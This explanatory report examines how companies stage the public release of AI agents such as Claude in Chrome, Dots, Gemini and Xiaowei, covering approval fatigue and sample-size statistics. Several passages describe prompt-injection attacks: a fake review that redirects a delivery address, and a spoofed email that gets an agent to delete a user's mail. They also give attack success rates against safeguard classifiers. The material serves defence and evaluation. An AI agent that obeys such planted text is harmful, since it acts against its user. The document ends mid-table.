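# Staged rollout and live experiments in the release of AI agents to consumers

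## What is a staged rollout, and what changes when the product can act?

A staged rollout is the release of a product to successively larger or less restricted groups of users, with a decision before each new stage. Software companies adopted the practice because tests before release miss some faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company puts new code into service, explains that a test environment never completely matches the real one and that tests probably do not cover every situation. A staged rollout limits the number of people affected by a fault that gets through. Companies now release consumer AI agents in similar ways. These are AI systems, offered to the general public, that take actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages.

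### One purchase, from request to payment

A chatbot answers questions, and the user takes any action that follows. In an example from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot helps someone draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. A user might ask it for a new dishwasher filter and set a limit of $40. According to Meta (2026), Muse turns a goal into a plan, opens a browser and fills out forms. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the browser runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in Meta's data centres, and that the user can see it.

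The agent first reads search results, product pages, reviews and perhaps, if the user has connected a mailbox, the old receipt with the dishwasher's model number. Strangers wrote most of this text. The agent's language model then decides which filter fits, which seller to use and whether faster delivery is worth three dollars, largely on criteria the user never stated.

Muse begins acting before it pays, because every click sends data to the shop's server, and even an unfinished checkout can give the shop a delivery address. Meta therefore runs a second agent, Sentinel, on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Before buying the filter, Muse shows an approval prompt, a request for the user to confirm the action. If the user agrees, Link, Stripe's payment service, generates a single-use card number to keep the real card details hidden. The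 shop then takes the money and packs the filter. The order is now in the shop's records, and changing Muse cannot delete it.

Real tasks rarely follow such a simple sequence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent perceives, plans, acts, reflects on the result and learns from it. If the filter is out of stock, the agent repeats the loop. An early mistake about the model number affects every later step.

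### How companies release ordinary software

The simplest tool is the feature flag, a remote switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users without a new installation. A company can ship the code for a new checkout page to every phone with the switch off, turn it on for its own staff, and turn it on for customers a week later. In June 2025, blank fields in a policy update set off faulty code that had no flag, crashing part of Google's cloud service and taking down products at other companies. The code had already passed through a region-by-region rollout, but a rollout tests only the code that runs during it, and nothing had caused this code to run. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes a Google statement saying that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging.

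A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first and compares its behaviour with the old version. In an example from Google, the new version fails on 20% of requests but serves only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, instead of the 20% a full release would have produced. An overall rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, so engineers measure the canary and the rest of the service (the control) separately. If the two diverge too far, they pause or reverse the release. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

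In a percentage rollout, the share of users grows in steps. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at Uber and give this example of a five-day schedule:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the new feature | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Comparison group without it | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
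| Users outside the comparison | 98% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Software monitors measures such as the share of sessions that crash or end in an order. The engineer decides beforehand how large a change triggers an alert, for example a worsening of more than 2%. Such a threshold is a stop criterion if the company has decided in advance that crossing it will halt or reverse the release. The company can also decide when to enlarge the group by estimating risk rather than following a fixed schedule. One of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested calculates how many more users the company can expose while keeping the probability of a given loss, such as lost trips from more than 1,000 users, below a set limit.

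Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes a simpler version of the same process for Android app developers. The developer picks a percentage of users, Google's store chooses them at random, and nobody tells them that they are in the early group. The percentage doesn't rise until the developer raises it. The store offers staged rollouts only for updates, not for an app's first publication.

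An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. A canary release is similar enough that Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises keeping the two separate because an A/B test measures whether a new version is better, which can take days of data, while a canary release is meant to detect whether it is broken, which engineers want to know within minutes or hours. A shopping agent could win an A/B test because users complete more purchases with it, even if it buys the wrong thing more often.

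Rollback means returning users to an earlier version of the software. For a service that runs on the company's own servers, *Canary Release* describes it as simply rerouting users to the old version. Installed software is harder to roll back. When a developer halts a staged rollout in Google's app store, users who already have the update keep it.

Large operators now automate much of this. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025 and responded by releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. On one of its systems, changes go to free-plan customers first. That system's release process ran more than 50 times in seven days, a pace that makes sense only if bad changes are easy to reverse.

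### Three things called a "live experiment"

Companies and their critics both describe agent launches as experiments on the public. The phrase covers three practices that produce very different evidence.

A randomised comparison is an experiment in the scientific sense. Chance decides who gets which version, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the version must be the cause. The experiment shows only the version's effect on what the company chose to measure.

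A staged release adds a decision at each step about whether to expand, wait or go back. It may include a randomised comparison, as Uber's does, but it doesn't have to. Meta first limited Muse to adults in the United States, which capped the number of people exposed but created no control group. Companies also start with employees, paying subscribers or people on a waiting list. These groups differ from the later public, so a product that works well for enthusiasts may still work badly for other people. In China, a limited release to selected users of a live product is usually called gray testing.

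At its loosest, the phrase means a mass launch from which the company learns as it goes. The company doesn't try the product on a smaller group first and has no comparison group, so it learns only from complaints, news reports and telemetry (the records of use and errors that a product sends back to its maker). It can compare this month with last month, but Google warns against before-and-after comparisons even for ordinary services, because so much else changes over time. For example, a company may end up comparing a Monday release with a weekend. Zhao and colleagues list releasing a feature to all users at once and releasing it without proper monitoring as improper practices.

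A release is staged, rather than a mass launch, if someone could have decided, based on evidence, not to expand it further. The product's label doesn't settle this. "Research preview" means that a product is open to some users although its maker says it is unfinished, and a company can use that label for a careful trial with a few hundred people or for an app that anyone may download.

Canary releases and A/B tests compare a new version with an old one, but the first public version of an agent has no predecessor. The company can compare users with the agent to users without it, but the second group encounters no agent errors, so the comparison cannot show whether the error rate is acceptable, and someone has to choose an absolute limit.

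### GPT-2 and the staged release of a model

Before there were consumer agents, AI developers used the term "staged release" differently, to mean publishing successively larger versions of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back the larger versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company was concerned that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

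At each stage OpenAI released a larger model, but the audience stayed the same because anyone could download every version. Between releases the company did research, some of it with four outside institutions. Cornell University, for example, studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. By November OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse and released the full model. The delay had become less effective by then, because students at Brown University had published a similar model in August, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version.

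A developer who publishes a downloadable model cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. Those copies also send back no usage data, which is partly why OpenAI had to look for misuse by reading public forums. A plan to start with a hosted service can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and intended to publish the weights (the trained parameters) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

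A hosted agent such as Muse looks much safer by this standard, because its maker can monitor it, change it overnight or shut it down. But the maker can't recall emails the agent has already sent, just as no one can recall a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

### What changes when the product acts

Google's canary arithmetic allows a service to fail a certain share of requests, and a small canary uses up little of that allowance. This is sensible when a failure means a page that does not load, since the user can load it again, but it fits badly when one failure can send a private document to the wrong person. Google acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak. With an agent, the excluded cases are the main worry. They are irreversible actions, meaning things an agent does outside its own software that a rollback cannot undo.

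Real-world effects also limit two common ways to test without involving customers. Engineers can generate artificial requests, but Google warns that on a billing system these might start charging real credit cards. They can also copy live requests to the new version and discard its responses, but an agent that receives a copy might still order a second dishwasher filter. Engineers can block the final click, but then the test omits the step that does the damage.

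*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can take different paths through the same task on different runs, and that changing its prompts, model or tools can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. One successful purchase is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. Websites change too, so a shop that redesigns its checkout page may break an agent even if the agent's maker has released nothing new. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that canary releases are standard for software but have had little formal study for models whose incoming data shifts over time.

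Long tasks make it harder to decide how long a canary release should last. Google advises running one for at least as long as one unit of work takes, which for a web page is a few seconds. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and one task Meta mentions, getting a better price for a car, could take weeks. Almost no such tasks would finish during a canary release of a few hours. An update can also arrive while an agent is partway through a task. Ge and colleagues report that when Anthropic updated its Claude Research system, a team of agents that searches for information, it ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across gradually to avoid disrupting work in progress.

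Finally, outsiders can attack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page through the same channel and can't reliably tell which words are instructions. A fake review of the dishwasher filter could contain an instruction to change the delivery address. The same trick may make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but Qi and colleagues write that it can make an agent run unauthorised code or take irreversible actions. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw has since been patched. Meta lists theft of private data and forced actions on the user's behalf among the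 known risks of its own agents.

Designers can limit the damage. Google's Chrome browser separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. But an agent must be allowed to click and type on a shop's site to buy anything there, and the shop's pages carry reviews by strangers, which could contain text meant to mislead the agent.

Prompt injection also makes the early stages of a rollout less informative about the later ones. If a random 1% of users get the product, they will encounter roughly 1% of the crashes that a full release would produce. But attackers choose when to act, and they may not think an agent with ten thousand users is worth the effort of writing a trap. A first stage with no reported problems is therefore much better evidence about crashes than about attacks. OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-2, when it monitored public forums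 and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that the most capable groups, such as those backed by states, were also the hardest to observe.

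## Who gets an agent first, and what is it allowed to do?

The simplest way to limit an early release is to cap the number of users. A company can also restrict who those users are, where they live, which websites and accounts the agent may reach, and which actions it may take without asking. The company can loosen any one of these limits without changing the others. From December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered its browser agent to the same group, its paying subscribers. In August, it changed how much the agent could do without their approval.

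### Choosing the people

Employees often get an agent first. Claude in Chrome, launched as Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on web pages. Anthropic's staff used early versions to schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle routine expense reports. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) opened a waiting list for the first outside test and asked for people who were comfortable with an AI acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

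Those testers volunteered, but Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging and payments app WeChat, seems to have picked the testers for its assistant Xiaowei. *微信原生AI助手小微灰测怎么获得内测资格？* (机型向导录, 2026) reported that Tencent's customer service was telling users they could not apply and had to wait for the feature to reach them. This self-published account is a weak source. If it is right, some testers found a new button in a familiar app and may not have known that the product was unfinished.

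Many agents go first to the subscribers who pay the most. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in tiers, including a free one, Plus at $20 a month and Pro from $100 a month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list many features released in this order. In September 2026, a new model for office work and coding went to Pro users before Plus users. In October, a version of ChatGPT that mixes text with diagrams and calculators went to Plus and Pro users a day before free users. Because OpenAI releases so many kinds of features this way, releasing an agent in the same order is not in itself a sign of caution. The order does keep the number of early users down, which limits both the harm and the computing bill.

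Companies also restrict agents by age and location. OpenAI offered Dots, agents that keep working between conversations, only to adults, and at first Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get them. Google's Gemini agent can phone businesses in the United States, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

### Choosing the powers

The first users need limits on what the agent can access and do, because a cap on the number of users does not protect those who are included.

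In its pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from whole categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Users could also grant or withdraw access to individual sites. A block on banking sites still protects users as the rollout expands, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything useful on those sites.

Agents differ in how much they may do without the user. At the cautious end, the agent prepares an action and the user carries it out. 虎嗅网's *这次，微信赌上了一切* (June 2026) reported that Xiaowei, in its early test, drafted messages but waited for the user to confirm before sending them. It also found a nearby restaurant and filled in the order, but left the payment for the user to confirm. Dots work on their own for long periods but still need the user to approve a purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026)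 reported that when OpenAI added this payment function on 13 November 2026, users had to review the items and the total, pick a card and approve with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Claude in Chrome already goes further by default, with software deciding which actions are safe enough to proceed without the user.

A company can also test one capability separately from the rest of the product. In September 2026 Tencent was testing a feature that lets a user's Xiaowei assistant contact a friend's, for instance to find a time for dinner. According to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an "AI social" feature* (2026), the two assistants exchange information first, and the users step in to give authorisation and make key decisions.

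### Why people approve prompts by reflex

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which for a long time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an early figure from Anthropic's data, which showed that users approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

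If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

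Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may have worn down their attention, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI check that reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier had let through, so adding the human check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, leaving 110 commands that got past both.

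There are reasons not to apply these numbers directly to shopping. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier. The testers were also protecting someone else's files, and they were reading computer commands, which are harder to judge than a picture of a product and its price. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favors the classifier, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

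Users seem to consider an approval prompt more or less carefully depending on what it asks about. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. The higher rate shows that people are reading the plans, though they may reject one because they would rather do the job differently, not because it is dangerous. A consumer agent is therefore more likely to get a considered answer if it asks once, when the basket is full and the total is known, than if it asks at every click. A fingerprint check also proves who approved the purchase, but not that they looked at it.

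About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. A company that relies on these prompts has to expect many users to turn them off.

In 2025 Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence for its browser agent. In August 2026 it made a classifier the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

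### Claude in Chrome: 1,000 subscribers, then every paid plan

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic announced the pilot for 1,000 subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Anthropic had already tested the agent against prompt injection, with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, the agent was working through an inbox and deleted the user's emails after reading a message that appeared to come from the user's employer. The message requested the deletion for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary.

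With the new safeguards, the success rate of attacks fell from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend to users, so the results exclude any protection that approval prompts would have given. In a smaller set of tests on four types of browser-specific attack, such as invisible form fields and instructions hidden in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

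The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the remaining risk of 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", though he praised Anthropic's openness about the problem. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about such risks, and the experiment with dangerous commands has since given that doubt some support.

Anthropic went ahead with a small group because its own tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing, including what people ask for, which sites they visit, and how hostile content appears there. It wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release but named no figure. It also called the safety work urgent because browser agents were already emerging, and planned to share what it learned with developers who build such agents on its models.

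On 24 November 2025 it opened the agent to all Max subscribers, and on 18 December to business customers and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan. It cited months of testing when announcing these steps, and in the first announcement it also referred readers to a separate account of the defences. By then the agent could also run scheduled tasks and work across several tabs, so the larger group received a more capable product than the first 1,000 users had started with.

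General availability followed in August 2026. Every paid plan already had the agent, and the main change was that a classifier now approved actions by default, although users could return to manual approval. Anthropic, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published new attack results to support the decision:

| Test | Model and protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot test, August 2025 | Claude, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
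| Pilot test, August 2025 | Claude, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| Test first developed for the pilot, rerun in 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, without extra safeguards | 0% |
| Stronger test, 2026 | Opus 4.5, without extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Stronger test, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Stronger test, 2026 | Opus 5, without extra safeguards | 3.8% |
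| Stronger test, 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, with current safeguards | 0% |
| Stronger test, 2026 | Fable 5, with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The names in the middle column are versions of Claude. Anthropic ran the 2026 version of the first test in Claude Cowork, a related product, and graded it differently, so the fall from 11.2% to zero is not an exact comparison. Anthropic retired the test once no attack succeeded, because it could no longer show whether one good defence was better than another. Its replacement uses material from professional attackers and counts only attacks that reached the model.

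The most revealing line in the table is Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025, the best protection Anthropic had when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. Against the attacks collected by 2026, it failed one time in six. Customers did not necessarily meet such attacks in late 2025, but the product was weaker against a skilled attacker than the tests of the time could show. The current zeros have the same limitation, since they cover only the attacks that Anthropic's testers have thought of so far, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

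Even so, safety evidence more plausibly determined the pace of this release than of any other. Anthropic named a specific danger, measured it, kept the first group small because of it, and published figures when it gave the agent more freedom. There is less evidence of this for the two steps in late 2025, which accounted for most of the growth in eligible users, because Anthropic had not said beforehand what result would justify them.

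### Dots: from Pro to Plus in nine weeks

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. A user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The Dot then works on a cloud computer. For example, it might monitor an internet bill, detect a price rise and look for a better deal. OpenAI first released Dots gradually to Pro subscribers and one of its business plans.

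OpenAI added new abilities one at a time, at first for a narrower group than could use the product. On 28 October it began letting Pro users in the United States text their Dot. The Dot could not text anyone else. On 13 November OpenAI added purchases, again for Pro users in the United States. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI also tested Dots with selected Plus subscribers during November.

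On 2 December OpenAI relaxed several limits at once. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide would get Dots, and that users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland would no longer have to wait. Plus users in the United States also got the purchasing function, 19 days after Pro users, and Dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager. If complaints rise after such a release, OpenAI will find it harder to tell whether the new users, the new countries or the new powers are the cause than if it had made one change at a time.

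In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman why only Pro subscribers had Dots at first. Altman said that Dots need a great deal of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, credited more efficient models for the move to Plus. The European release came later because regulatory approvals took longer.

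The pace of the rollout therefore depended on computing cost between tiers and on regulation between regions. Learning from early users could include learning about harm, but OpenAI did not present the December step as the result of any measured rate of errors or successful attacks. It did report that it had worked with outside firms to carry out extensive penetration testing of one function, the texting service. There were also commercial incentives, as work done by Dots did not count towards a subscriber's usage allowance for the first month.

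### Gemini: from paying subscribers to hundreds of millions

Google showed an agent called Gemini Spark at its developer conference in May 2026. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) illustrates the free release in November with a picture from that event. In the Gemini app, the user switches from "Chat" to "Task".

Google released Gemini's task mode in October 2026 to subscribers paying $19.99 a month. Five weeks later, on 17 November, it made the mode free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, quotes Google's estimate of the new audience as "hundreds of millions of people". On the same day, Google began giving the agent stronger powers, starting in the United States. The agent could phone businesses, pay with a substitute card number, take instructions by text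 message and act on emails the user forwarded to it.

This was the largest single publicly known expansion in any of the four releases, and Google made it while acknowledging that the agent still makes mistakes. The agent sometimes leaves the final click to the user, which reduces the damage a mistake can do. The newer functions were also limited to certain countries and states, so most countries in the free release did not get the phone-call function immediately.

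Google's announcement tied the free release to a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The new model may have made the agent cheap enough to offer to free users, though Google did not give cost as the reason. Competition is another plausible explanation, since Meta had opened its Muse agent to American adults ten weeks earlier and OpenAI had launched Dots three weeks after Meta's release. Public sources do not show which mattered more, and they include no results from the five paid weeks that would show whether the agent was ready for a larger audience.

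### Xiaowei: a gray test with 30 million daily users

In June 2026, Tencent began testing Xiaowei, an AI agent for WeChat, with a small group. WeChat has about 1.45 billion monthly accounts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter. In August, Tencent confirmed a small, limited test, but the size of the test and the agent's detailed functions and launch date were still not public, according to 观点网's *腾讯启动微信AI智能体小微灰度测试 由定制模型WeLM驱动* (2026).

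The quarter ended without a full release. On 18 November Tencent wrote in its results, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), that it had expanded the gray test to more users and more uses, and was connecting Xiaowei more closely with the shops and small apps inside WeChat to encourage transactions. The same day its public relations director, Zhang Jun, gave the first user figure, 30 million a day, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts. More people than that must have access, since not everyone who has the assistant uses it every day.

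This is still an early stage by percentage, but the number of people is enormous. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 tasks and each user gives it one task a day. A group of 1,000 users would see about one serious mistake every ten days, and a group of 30 million would see 3,000 every day. An outsider who hears a release called a "test" therefore learns very little about how much harm it can do.

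The risk stays down mainly because Xiaowei does little by itself. In the results call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, accepted that it was less powerful than Muse and said this was deliberate. Tencent wants to give all 1.4 billion users an adequate assistant first and add abilities as computing becomes more efficient, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). Lau expected Xiaowei to match Muse within a year or 18 months. This approach is the reverse of OpenAI's and Google's, which started by giving a strong agent to a few users.

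This plan keeps each person's exposure small for now, but it postpones the hardest step, which is adding stronger powers. Tencent will already have an enormous audience by then, so starting small again will require releasing those powers separately, to a few users at first. The test of assistants that contact each other suggests that Tencent can do this.

Computing cost clearly shaped the product, which runs mainly on WeLM, a relatively small model. But cost does not explain very well why the gray test has lasted so long. Lau estimated that serving every WeChat user would cost less per quarter than Tencent had spent on Yuanbao, its separate chatbot, in one quarter earlier in the year. The commentator 卫夕指北 guesses that Tencent is being cautious because WeChat holds so much of its users' personal information. In the entry on Xiaowei in its results, Tencent gives no new date and no reason for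 missing the old one.

### What set the pace

| Agent | First outside users | Later steps | Reason the company gave | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | All Max, November 2025; all paid plans, December 2025; automatic approval, August 2026 | Prompt injection, and the limits of internal tests | Safety evidence, most clearly at the first and last steps |
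| Dots | Pro and one business plan, September 2026 | Selected Plus users, November; all Plus users and Europe, December | Computing cost, learning from use, regulatory approval | Computing cost, with regulation in Europe |
| Gemini task mode | Paying subscribers, October 2026 | Free in six countries, November | A new model accompanied the free release | Unclear; cost and competition are both plausible |
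| Xiaowei | A small group, June 2026 | 30 million daily users by November; no full release | A basic assistant for everyone first, stronger abilities later | Computing cost for its abilities; unclear for its audience |

The last column is based only on what the companies have made public, and much of the staging happens privately. OpenAI described Dots as "rolling out gradually" even within the first group. It may have released them to 1% of Pro subscribers, compared error rates and paused when something went wrong, without anyone outside the company knowing. A missing safety figure is therefore weak evidence that a company had none, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company took a step because the agent passed a test or simply because the step became affordable.

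A delay would be more informative if the company explained it, because it would show that a result can stop a release. Only two of these four products had a publicly visible delay. OpenAI attributed its delay in Europe to regulators, and Tencent has not explained its delay.

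## What can a small release or an A/B test show about safety?

If the first stage of a release ends without a serious incident, the company can conclude that serious harm is rarer than some limit. That limit depends mainly on how many tasks the early users gave the agent, and with a thousand users it is higher than most people would guess.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does serious harm in a fraction p of its tasks, and that the tasks are independent, so that one going wrong makes no other more likely to go wrong. A single task is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n tasks are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves

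(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, which means that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If 1,000 users, the number in Anthropic's first Claude for Chrome pilot, each gave the agent 20 tasks and none caused serious harm, n would be 20,000 and the bound would be 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 tasks. If the company then released the agent to 10 million people who also gave it 20 tasks each, a rate at that bound would mean serious harm in 30,000 of the 200 million tasks.

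The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the clean record can't be used to tell which. If the agent did harm once in 100,000 tasks, about 82% of such trials would end without an incident, and the full release would still produce about 2,000 harmful tasks. To rule out rates above one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean tasks, or 20 from each of 150,000 users. The calculation still works if there is a single incident, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 2.4 per 10,000 in this example.

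The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harmful task. If people notice only one in ten, the same clean record supports a bound ten times as high, 1.5 harmful tasks per 1,000. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

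### Twenty tasks from one person are not twenty trials

Tasks from the same user tend to succeed or fail together. One user may have a mailbox in two languages, or a shop account with an old address, and the agent may repeatedly get that person's tasks wrong while the other 999 users see no problem. Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the outcomes of a user's tasks are unrelated and 1 if the tasks all succeed or all fail. With m tasks per user, n tasks in total provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

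Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample from 20,000 tasks to about 6,900 and raises the bound to 4.3 per 10,000. If ρ is 1, the company has in effect run only 1,000 trials, one per user, and the bound is 3 per 1,000 users. The full release could then include 30,000 people for whom every task is harmful, or 600,000 harmful tasks in total. A company with a fixed number of test tasks therefore learns more by spreading them over many users than by collecting many from a few enthusiasts.

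Users' results also depend on one another. If a popular shop redesigns its checkout page, agents may fail for thousands of people on the same afternoon. For shared failures like this, a week without failures among 100,000 users is only one observation, and no formula based on the number of tasks corrects for that.

### Checking the results every day

Engineers watch a release continuously, but ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the end. Suppose an A/B test compares complaints about two equally good versions. A single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the team looks five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten looks, it rises to about 19%.

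A false alarm causes some delay, but restarting the count after every fix can do more damage. Suppose an agent does harm in 1.5 of every 10,000 tasks, and the team responds to each incident with a patch that misses the cause, then starts a new count of 20,000 tasks. Each run has a 5% chance of being free of incidents by luck, but the chance that at least one of ten runs is clean is 40%. If the team expands the release after any clean run, its risk of expanding with the fault still present is therefore 40% over ten runs, not the 5% its rule was meant to allow.

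Sequential tests let a company check the results as often as it likes. In the classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the company names two rates in advance, for example an acceptable rate of 1 harmful task per 10,000 and an unacceptable rate of 10 per 10,000. After each task, software divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. Each harmful task multiplies this ratio by 10, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.9991.

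The company halts the release if the ratio reaches 20 and expands it if the ratio falls to 1/20. Two harmful tasks in the first 1,000 bring the ratio to about 41, so the release stops. Two in the first 2,000 bring it to about 16.5, so the release continues at its current size. If no task causes harm, the ratio falls to 1/20 after about 3,300 tasks. The company has at most a 5% chance of halting the release of an agent with the acceptable rate, and at most a 5% chance of expanding the release of one with the unacceptable rate, however often the engineers check. These guarantees still require independent tasks, and they hold only if nobody resets the ratio after a bad day.

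### What an A/B test is big enough to see

Randomisation makes a comparison fair, but a test still needs a very large number of tasks to detect a change in rare harms. With the usual settings (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it takes about 8,000 tasks in each group to detect a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 72%. Detecting a doubling of serious harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 tasks takes about 235,000 in each group. A company that stops when the satisfaction result is clear will therefore have far too few tasks to detect such an increase in harm reliably.

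*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. One agent answers customers who ask where their new card is, and it can order a replacement. Other AI models first score each new version on real or simulated conversations. Nubank then sends 1–5% of live traffic to the versions that pass, and increases the share if the results are good.

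During that stage the bank watches four measures:

- The transactional net promoter score comes from a survey right after the conversation and reflects how likely the customer is to recommend the service.
- The self-service rate is the share of support needs resolved without a human.
- The escalation rate tracks how often the agent hands a conversation to a human.
- The error rate tracks failures.

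Gupta and colleagues report these results from live A/B tests, in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in promoter score | Promoter score compared with expert human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
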